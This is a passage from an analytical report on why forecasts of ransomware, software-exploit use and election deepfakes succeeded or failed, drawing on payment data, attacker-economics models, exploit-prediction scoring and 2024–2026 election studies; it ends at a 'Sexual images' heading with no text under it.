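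The next complement was "ransomware as a service", in which developers lease their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom. Attackers no longer need to write the software themselves, which removes most of what they had to learn. According to Young and Yung, news coverage also helped ransomware spread, because each report of a successful attack drew in more criminals. In 2016 a Los Angeles hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its systems back.

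Criminals also began to specialise. "Initial access brokers" break into companies and sell the access. Other businesses provide servers and ignore police complaints about them, or launder the proceeds. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that brokers received about $14 million in traceable payments in 2025, less than 2 percent of what victims paid in ransoms that year. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, partly because stolen passwords and AI have made it easier to break into many companies.

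From about 2019, gangs also stole data before locking it and threatened to publish it. Backups, which Young and Yung had recommended as a defence, don't help against that threat.

### What the payment and incident figures show

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, produces the most widely used estimates of ransom payments. It collects payment addresses from ransom notes, criminal websites and firms that help victims, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Its estimates omit payments to addresses that nobody has reported. Other counts rely on "leak sites", where gangs name their victims and threaten to publish stolen data. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counts the names on more than 70 leak sites.

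| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms traced (Chainalysis) | $892 million in 2024 | $820 million in 2025 |
| Median ransom (Chainalysis) | $12,738 in 2024 | $59,565 in 2025 |
| Share of victims who paid (Chainalysis) | 63.8% in 2024 | 28.8% in 2025 |
| Victims named on leak sites (Check Point Research) | 977 in the first quarter of 2024 | 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026 |

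The apparent fall in ransomware payments in 2025 may not be real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares a revised total for 2024 with a first count for 2025. Chainalysis originally put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as more payments came to light. It expects the 2025 total to rise to about $900 million in the same way. The first count for 2025 was about 1 percent higher than the first count for 2024. Payments are still well below their 2023 peak of about $1.25 billion.

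The growth in attacks is also uncertain. Gangs can invent victims, and companies that pay quickly often never appear on a leak site. When more companies refuse to pay, leak sites therefore list more victims, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If the payment rates in the table apply to all victims, the share who refused rose from 36 to 71 percent. That alone could nearly double the number of listed victims, which is more than the 50 percent rise in claimed attacks in 2025.

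Official figures can be much lower. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $12 million in ransomware losses for 2024, because it counts only what victims choose to report and leaves out lost business, which is often the largest cost. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year.

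Police action has hurt particular gangs more than the ransomware trade as a whole. In February 2024, an international operation seized the servers of LockBit, then the leading gang. Google Cloud reports that the number of victims listed on leak sites still reached a record in 2025 as other gangs took over, and LockBit was back in fourth place by early 2026.

### Why few people saw it coming

Young and Yung foresaw how ransomware would work, including the electronic payment. They did not say when it would become common, so their work was more a warning about capability than a forecast of uptake. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist who answered the 2014 survey, came close to predicting the pattern of harm. He expected manufacturers or utilities to suffer damage "in the billions" that would build up slowly enough for people to accept it "as just another cost".

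Most of the prominent warnings focused on a single catastrophe. Pew asked about one attack in both surveys, so enormous damage from thousands of smaller ones would not have counted. Panetta ranked threats by their worst outcome, which put criminals below states and terrorists. But a criminal gang came closest to his scenario in the United States. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline for several days, causing shortages along the East Coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. A London hospital trust found that a patient died in 2024 partly because a ransomware attack on a laboratory company had delayed a blood test.

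Computer security analysts also had little reason to study payment systems, where the decisive change took place. The expert who dismissed the 2004 book was judging the technique. By February 2016, more than two years after CryptoLocker appeared, the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment described ransomware as an increasingly popular tool for extortion.

An analyst in 1996 could have identified payment as the main obstacle to ransomware, and would then have had good reason to reassess the threat when Bitcoin appeared. This reasoning would not have given a precise date for ransomware's growth, since CryptoLocker came more than four years after Bitcoin, and large companies became the main targets only several years after that.

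### Terrorists and cryptocurrency

Terrorists could use Bitcoin as soon as extortionists could, and analysts began to worry that they would. In 2014 an Islamic State supporter published an essay urging people to donate in bitcoin. Yet uptake stayed low. In August 2020 the US Justice Department announced its largest seizure of terrorist cryptocurrency until then, millions of dollars tied to al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the armed wing of Hamas. Ransomware gangs took in hundreds of millions that year. US Treasury officials said in early 2024 that terrorist groups still preferred traditional ways of moving money.

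Different financial needs explain much of why extortionists use cryptocurrency more than terrorist groups do. An extortionist has to collect money quickly from unwilling strangers worldwide, and has no good way to do so without cryptocurrency. Terrorist groups get much of their money from taxes on people they control, local crime, state sponsors or sympathisers. They can move it as cash or through hawala, an informal network of brokers who settle debts among themselves. They also spend much of it on wages, food and weapons in places where few people accept bitcoin.

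Bitcoin also exposes the two groups to different risks. Every transaction appears on a public ledger, and investigators can often connect it to real people. A ransomware victim who pays has usually done nothing wrong, and the gang may live in a country that won't arrest its members, but a donor to a terrorist group can go to prison. In April 2023 the armed wing of Hamas told its supporters to stop sending bitcoin, for their own safety.

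Estimates of terrorists' use of cryptocurrency can be far too high. In October 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that digital wallets linked to the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad had received as much as $93 million. Elliptic, the tracing company whose research the newspaper had used, replied that there was no evidence the group had raised close to that much. Some of the wallets probably belonged to brokers who also handled other customers' money. The newspaper corrected its article.

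## Which software flaws attackers use

Ransomware gangs, spies and other hackers often break in through software flaws, using exploits, which are code or techniques that take advantage of a flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the most common way in during 2025, accounting for 32 percent of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant team investigated.

This case has more data than any other in this comparison, because researchers and companies publish the software flaws they find and security companies watch for attacks on them. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in those months.

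Someone who forecast an attack on every serious flaw would overshoot nearly every time, yet much security advice assumes that an attacker who can exploit a flaw eventually will.

### The work-averse attacker

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tries to explain why attackers leave so many flaws alone. It models criminals who attack computers in bulk and already have a working exploit. A reliable new exploit has a large fixed cost, while keeping the old one going costs almost nothing. The old one loses value only slowly, as people install the software makers' patches. After time t, the number of machines still open to it is N × θ × e^(−λt), where N is the number of target machines, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate of patching.

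The criminals can pay for a new exploit now or carry on with the old one. Waiting postpones the cost but gives up income from machines that only the new exploit can reach. The main equation gives the best time to switch:

T* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ_new − θ_old) × N ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T* | Time until the attacker introduces the new exploit |
| C | One-off cost of the new exploit, given what the attacker already has |
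| r | Revenue from each compromised machine |
| δ | Discount rate, or how quickly future money loses value for the attacker |
| λ | Rate at which owners patch their machines |
| θ_old, θ_new | Share of machines the attacker can reach without and with the new exploit |
| N | Total number of target machines |

The equation applies only if the amount in square brackets is at least 1. Below that, the attacker in the model has no reason to wait.

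The table shows how long the attacker waits in an invented example where each machine brings in $1 and δ and λ are both 1 percent a day.

| Cost of the new exploit | Wait if it reaches 18,000 more machines | Wait if it reaches no more machines |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 691 days | 921 days |
| $9,500 | 621 days | 916 days |
| $9,000 | None | 910 days |
| $1,000 | None | 691 days |
| $100 | None | 461 days |

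A 10 percent fall in the cost of a new exploit can lead an attacker to use it without waiting if it opens up many machines, but if it opens up none, the attacker still waits more than a year after a 99 percent fall.

Allodi and colleagues draw three main predictions from the model. Mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would reach the same machines. They will prefer flaws that take little work to exploit. They will typically wait more than 100 days before adopting a new exploit. The model applies the switching condition repeatedly, with the old exploit as the existing alternative.

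### The test on Symantec's data

To test these predictions, Allodi and colleagues used records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. They followed each computer for up to three years and finished collecting the data in July 2013. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's title are about 2.3 million records, each describing a pair of attacks and the time between them. The data contain only 1,573 distinct signatures, which are the patterns the software uses to recognise attacks.

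In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Attackers used two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception to the one-exploit rule. But the exploit code for one flaw was nearly a copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no extra work, which fits the model. The results for server software were less clear.

Attackers were also slow to switch to new flaws. About 800 days passed before a second attack was as likely to target a new flaw as the old one. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. They used the same Symantec records, so the two findings are not independent.

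The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. When the new flaw was easy to exploit, the number of machines attacked was about 37 percent lower, other things being equal. This is consistent with attackers needing fewer victims to recover a smaller cost. But the full statistical model explained only about 13 percent of the variation in the number of machines attacked, so other factors also matter.

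A shortage of people who can write good exploits might also explain the pattern, since most flaws would then go unused even if attackers did not mind the work. Allodi and colleagues doubt this explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets. Allodi and Etalle (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, note that the exploit kits sold there, ready-made packages for attacking computers in bulk, usually contained only three or four exploits. Sellers had thousands of published flaws to choose from but apparently saw little gain in adding more.

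### BlueKeep, Spectre and Log4Shell

The model helps explain why two of the most alarming flaws of recent years led to few attacks, while attackers used another at once.

In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-access feature of older versions of Windows. Experts widely expected attackers to exploit it with a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Two years earlier, the WannaCry worm had used a different Windows flaw and disrupted much of England's health service. Microsoft even patched unsupported versions of Windows, and the US National Security Agency urged people to install the fix. Scans found nearly a million exposed computers. Microsoft said the flaw might never turn up in malicious software, but warned against assuming that it wouldn't.

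A public exploit for the flaw appeared in September 2019. In early November researchers saw the first mass attack, which tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software and crashed many machines but did not spread by itself. Microsoft had correctly predicted that the flaw would be used in malicious software, but the expected worm never appeared, so forecasts of one overshot.

Patching can't be the whole explanation, because more than 800,000 computers were still exposed in early July. Criminals could already use guessed or stolen passwords to get in through the same remote-access feature, and for many of them this was more dependable than BlueKeep, which was hard to exploit reliably.

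Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, were processor design flaws that affected most computers and many phones. They could let one program read another program's secret data, such as passwords. Within a month AV-TEST, a German security institute, had collected 139 samples of code related to the flaws, but most seemed to be tests. The samples were evidence of capability and perhaps of interest, but no large criminal campaign using the flaws has come to light since. An attacker generally has to be running code on the machine already, and by then there are easier ways to steal a password. A new exploit would take work to develop and add almost no victims.

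By contrast, attackers quickly exploited Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to log their activity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, traced the first attempts to exploit it to nine days before the disclosure, and Check Point counted more than 800,000 attempts in the first 72 hours of the outbreak. Some of these came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines, but criminals and state groups were attacking within days. Under the model, attackers had no reason to wait, because the exploit took very little work and reached so many new machines.

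Even so, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found in July 2022 that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted, though it noted that nobody had a complete count.

### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

BlueKeep scored 9.8 on the standard ten-point severity scale and Log4Shell scored 10, so their ratings would not have distinguished them. The scale measures how much damage a flaw allows, not whether anyone will use it.

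*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), presented the first version of a system for estimating how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw. That version covered the twelve months after the flaw's disclosure. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, now publishes daily EPSS scores, which give the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

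*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the system's main inputs, which include the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its severity measures, online mentions and any public exploit code. The system also uses attacks recorded by sensors and by honeypots, which are decoy computers, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). A machine-learning model determines the weight of each input. The third version was trained on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023).

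The Brier score is of little use here, as it is for other rare events. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines two better measures. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that were flagged.

Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and attackers will use 100 of them. A system that flags 120 flaws, including 80 of those 100, has an efficiency of 67 percent and a coverage of 80 percent. Its F1 score is twice the product of efficiency and coverage divided by their sum, or about 0.73. Flagging all 10,000 flaws would give 100 percent coverage but an efficiency of 1 percent and an F1 score of about 0.02.

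*SecScore* (2024) reports an F1 score of 0.728 for the third version of the system, up from 0.451 for the second and 0.299 for the first. The number of inputs grew from 16 in the first version to 1,477 in the third. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the first version forecast a full year and the third only 30 days. F1 also doesn't measure whether attackers exploit 10 percent of the flaws that the system scores at 10 percent.

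Some of the system's inputs are signs that an attack is near or has begun, so the system should be better at tracking a rise in attacks than at predicting one on the day a flaw becomes public. But unlike the forecasters of nuclear terrorism or drones, it can make thousands of forecasts and learn from the results every month.

Estimates of the share of software flaws that attackers ever use vary by source. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the investment firm a16z, cites a figure of about 6 percent. Figures for flaws from a single recent year are lower, partly because attackers have had less time to use them.

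Counts of exploited flaws differ widely, even for the same six months. For the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck added 495 to its list. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 and puts the number on the US government's list at 82.

### Time from disclosure to exploitation

The best-known measure of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use has fallen, which is not what we would expect if attackers were slow to adopt new exploits. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers began exploiting flaws before a patch was available. A flaw exploited before there is a patch is called a zero-day.

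An average of −7 days can come from attacks spread over months. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 10 days before and a third 49 days after, the average is −7, even though no attack came a week before a patch. The metrics in Mandiant's annual report (2026) come from investigations of targeted attacks, which are more likely than ordinary mass crime to involve zero-days.

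VulnCheck's figures cover a wider range of attacks and look much less dramatic. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, finds that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which is still a long time. The median includes old flaws that attackers first used in 2026.

Other measures show less change. Attackers had used 23.4 percent of the exploited flaws by the day of publication, compared with 28.9 percent in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6 percent for 2024, so the share shows no steady trend. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time to a flaw's inclusion on the US government's list fell from 8.5 to 5 days.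 That list is selective, and the median also depends on how quickly officials add flaws to it.

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average came too early for AI agents to have caused it. Ezra and Zhang give averages of 44 days for 2020–21, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Whether AI has broken the model

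AI could undermine the model by making new exploits cheap. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for an attack's worth to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker makes $2 from each victim and an exploit costs $10,000. Attacking a program with a million users could make almost $2 million, while attacking one with 1,000 users would lose $8,000. If AI cut the cost of an exploit to $500, the second attack would make $1,500. Carlini and colleagues therefore expected AI to expose the "long tail", the huge number of little-used programs that had not been worth attacking. They also expected it to raise the profit per victim, for instance by searching stolen emails for blackmail material.

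Carlini and colleagues tested the first idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. An AI model flagged possible flaws in 54 of them, and manual checks confirmed 19, three of them highly severe. The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the human work. The model could not yet test the flaws by itself, and they judged such attacks still too expensive to be worthwhile.

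The formula compares an attack with doing nothing, but a criminal who already has a working exploit compares a new attack with continuing to use the old exploit, as in Allodi's model. An attack worth $1,500 is unattractive if the same week's work with the old exploit brings in $5,000. Cheap new exploits will therefore change behaviour most where they reach new victims or where the old exploit is becoming less effective.

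There is now good evidence that the upfront work of building an exploit has fallen. Ezra and Zhang cite a 2017 RAND study in which professionals took a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a zero-day. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an attacker using AI agents went from an empty workspace to a first victim in under four hours, using flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage because the PaperCut flaws were already public, but the difference is still very large.

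AI agents can also find exploits from very little information. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose own agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. The developer could have used it long before the public patch.

Other parts of an attack haven't become easier by as much. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, the original account of the PaperCut campaign, counts 440 compromised installations in 48 countries. But the attacker gained full administrator control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3 percent. It is also unclear how the attacker meant to make money from the access.

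Attackers are using more flaws, but estimates of the increase vary. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, so flaws that already had patches account for more than half of the increase. Google's researchers raise the possibility that AI is helping attackers turn patches and public announcements into exploits. VulnCheck's larger count rose only 10 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

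Attackers are still highly selective. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in early 2026. Part of the fall reflects a surge in disclosures, many of them from defenders using AI. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, Garrity could confirm attacks on 14, or 1.3 percent.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* contrasts these figures with warnings of a "vulnpocalypse", meaning mass attacks on a wave of newly found flaws. Garrity concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the hype. It is too soon to judge the warnings, because attackers often take months or years to use a flaw and the data end before the PaperCut campaign.

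The expected shift by attackers toward less widely used software is also hard to confirm. Flaws in software for managing websites made up a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in early 2026, a larger share than usual, and many of these were in small add-ons for WordPress. But the number of exploited flaws of this kind began to climb in 2024, when security companies started registering far more of them, so at least part of the rise comes from better record-keeping.

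These results fit the second table in this section better than the idea that the model has failed completely. PaperCut gave the attacker hundreds of organisations that an older exploit might not have reached, so the attack came quickly once an exploit took little work to develop. A second exploit for the same version of a program would still add few victims. Recent figures mostly cover how soon attackers first use a flaw, so they test only the third prediction. Testing the other two would require repeating the Symantec study to see whether attackers now keep several exploits for the same version or take on harder flaws.

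AI may also have made public exploit code a less reliable sign that attackers will use a flaw. VulnCheck (2026) found more than 14,400 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses public exploit code as an input, so it will have to give less weight to the useless examples.

### Mass criminals and state groups

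The work-averse model was not meant to describe intelligence agencies. In its main equation, C/r is the number of machines an attacker must compromise to recover the cost of an exploit. That number may be in the thousands for a criminal who earns a dollar from each machine, but it may be one for an agency that badly wants a single ministry's emails. Such an agency has good reason to pay for a new exploit even when cheaper ones still work on other targets.

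State groups can also be patient. Allodi and Etalle model an attack in two stages, a break-in that takes few resources and then a long search for the real target that takes many. The second stage loses value over time, so attackers with few resources usually stop after the first. A state group can spend months searching. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall but 122 days in espionage cases.

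Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help states less than criminals, because states already have enough money and experts. Part of their reasoning, that AI models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, was written in May 2025 and is now out of date. A year later, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, although mistakes probably kept the exploit from working properly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Their main point may still hold, since a group that could always afford exploits gains less when the price falls. The number of newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck linked to named state groups fell 13 percent in 2025, although such links are often uncertain.

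The richest criminals may have as little reason as states to wait for a patch, because a single large ransom can pay for an expensive exploit. Of the flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware in 2025, 56.4 percent first came to light through zero-day attacks. But some ransomware gangs may only have copied attacks that others began. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups exploited a flaw before its patch and three more did so afterwards. Making attacks easier to copy helps the later groups most, which would fit Google's finding that most of the recent growth is in flaws that already have a patch.

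## Deepfakes in elections, fraud and sexual abuse

A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. The word comes from a Reddit user who posted fake sexual videos of actresses in late 2017. Politicians and researchers soon warned that deepfakes would disrupt elections. They were right that the technology would become cheap and convincing, but deepfakes have done far more known harm through sexual abuse and fraud than by disrupting elections.

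### The election warnings

In 2018 Senator Marco Rubio warned that a fabricated video of a politician could appear on the eve of an election. That year the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the same danger in their paper *Deep Fakes*, which also covered sexual exploitation and blackmail. In January 2019 the American intelligence agencies judged that foreign adversaries "probably will attempt" to use deepfakes in influence campaigns. That June Adam Schiff, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, urged social media companies to act before deepfakes spoiled the 2020 election.

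The intelligence agencies forecast only that someone would try, without saying when, and they were right. The Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't* reports that Russian intelligence services aimed to use AI to influence American voters in 2024, without clear success. In 2018, a group of researchers bet cocktails on a more exact forecast, that a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views by the end of that year before anyone debunked it. Those who bet against it won.

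The fake that most alarmed Congress before Schiff's hearing was a real video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down, without using AI, to make her sound drunk.

### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-2

Fabricated text caused similar worries. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes by predicting the next word, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news, impersonation and phishing. The company feared that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued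 for release.

OpenAI then published the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 percent of the full size and the next was about a quarter. In August 2019 OpenAI released a version half the full size. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it planned to release the full model within months, unless misuse or its partners' research changed that. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI had found no malicious use by then, although its partners had shown that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles. Five other groups had already replicated the full model when OpenAI released it that November.

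OpenAI had taken a precaution against misuse it thought possible, without saying how likely the misuse was, but the episode later became a standard example of a false alarm. The quiet nine months were also weak evidence of how people would use the much stronger models that came later. OpenAI's list of misuses has held up better than the warnings that focused on elections, because it included impersonation and phishing.

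### The University College London ranking

In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison at University College London, using 20 possible crimes collected from academic papers, news reports and popular culture. They brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police, government and security agencies for two days. Their ranking of the crimes covered the next 15 years and used four criteria: the harm a crime could do, the criminal's profit or other gain, how easy the crime would be, and how hard it would be to stop (*'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*, 2020).

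Fake audio and video came first. The table gives the six crimes that caused the most concern.

| Crime | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fake audio and video | Widespread in sexual abuse and fraud, with little measurable effect on elections |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No known attack |
| Tailored phishing | Common, and criminals use AI to write the messages |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Many demonstrations, but little known large-scale harm |
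| Large-scale blackmail | Sexual blackmail is common, sometimes with fake images |
| AI-written fake news | Common, with little measurable effect |

The participants ranked their concerns but gave no probabilities, so the exercise can't be given a Brier score, and its 15-year period runs until about 2035. They still chose the right tool, and one of their examples, a criminal who poses as a couple's child on a video call to get money, was close to what fraudsters later did.

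However, none of the 20 crimes was specifically the making of sexual images. The closest was AI-assisted stalking, which the group ranked low. According to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*, this was because stalking is extremely damaging to individuals but "could not operate at scale". The same reasoning would have led the group to underestimate sexual deepfakes, because an app can serve a million abusers even if each may target only one classmate or former partner.

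### Election deepfakes in 2024

In early 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk. At the end of the year, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviewed every case of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections worldwide.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Another four cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. They also estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

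Propagandists mostly used these older methods. In the American election, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", such as misleading edits and staged scenes, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

AI makes each fake cheaper to produce, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution was always the harder part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake costs $300 to make by hand and $20,000 to spread. If AI cuts the production cost to $1, the propagandist saves only about 1.5 percent of the total. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people readily accept a crude fake if it fits what they already believe, while even an excellent one rarely convinces anyone else. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* describes similar evidence from Europe, where the Alan Turing Institute identified 27 viral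 AI-generated items that mostly reached people who already agreed with their message.

The most famous American case was a robocall in January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The law may have deterred most imitators. The consultant behind the call was fined $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

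It is more plausible that a deepfake affected the vote in Slovakia. Just before the country's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss vote-rigging. His party lost by about five points. One clip is unlikely to account for that whole margin, but nobody can rule out a smaller effect.

### The midterms of 2026

Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* attributed AI's limited role that year partly to campaigns' own interests. Its argument, which was out of date within two years, was that most campaigns would not risk their reputations on tools they couldn't control and that professionals didn't fabricate material about their opponents.

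The Wesleyan Media Project had identified 164 American political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). It later counted 289 ads and more than $187 million in spending, compared with under $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Wright, *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, 2026). This later count is almost certainly too low, because reviewers can't always spot AI by eye and many ads carry no label. Rogelberg reports that over 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclosure (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Still, the known AI ads made up less than 3 percent of all political ad spending, which passed $7 billion (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

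Many of these ads were obvious jokes or exaggerations, so the total does not measure deception. Others were harder to recognise as fake. PolitiFact describes lifelike ads in which James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appears to say things he never said. KEYT reports that one Talarico video had an AI label so faint that Hany Farid, an expert on fake images, missed it at first.

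Talarico won, and two articles conclude that AI-generated ads did not sway voters: Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). The election results are weak evidence for this, because Republicans and their allies paid for 82 percent of the ads and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Their candidates might have done slightly better or slightly worse without the ads, though the results do make a very large effect unlikely.

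Persuasion may not have been the main aim either. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos are meant to spread among online supporters and bring in followers and donations. One showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as a Batman-like hero. It got more than five million views, but Pratt lost in the primary.

Foreign governments also kept trying to spread disinformation with AI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fake news stories. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

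### What the counts can miss

Lists of known fakes leave out those that nobody recognised and those that circulated privately. NPR (2024) interviewed a trader in Jaipur, India, whose friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes on WhatsApp, where outsiders can't count them. The lists also miss some cheap fakes, so the seven-to-one ratio is misleading only if they miss a larger share of AI fakes. They might, because a good deepfake looks like an ordinary video.

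Another reply is that the damage is slow. One form of this damage is that once people know about deepfakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Such claims can be hard to check. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center found that most popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated media, even their own.

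Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' fear that voters will start to doubt what is real. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe the same worry among election officials. The experts and officials may be right, but trust in news and politics was already falling in many countries before deepfakes existed. Nobody can score a forecast that AI will "erode trust" unless it gives a measure, a date and a way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

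### What AI can do in a persuasion experiment

AI can be persuasive even though its impact so far has been low. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI's main advantage was that it could supply much more information much faster. When the researchers restricted it to human speeds and message lengths, experts could match it after coaching.

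*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises other experiments with similar findings. Answers full of facts were persuasive, but studies differ on how much tailoring a message to the individual helps.

Participants in such experiments have agreed to talk with a chatbot, but few people otherwise ask one about an election. Bode and Groome cite a survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If a biased chatbot had shifted the views of everyone in that group by a hypothetical 10 percentage points, average opinion among all adults would have moved by only 0.8 points.

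The experiments also don't support the deepfake warnings of 2018. AI was persuasive in conversation because it could supply a lot of information, and a fabricated clip contains very little. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which fake videos worked as well as genuine ones. The study shows what deepfakes are capable of, but even genuine campaign videos rarely change many votes.

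### Sexual images

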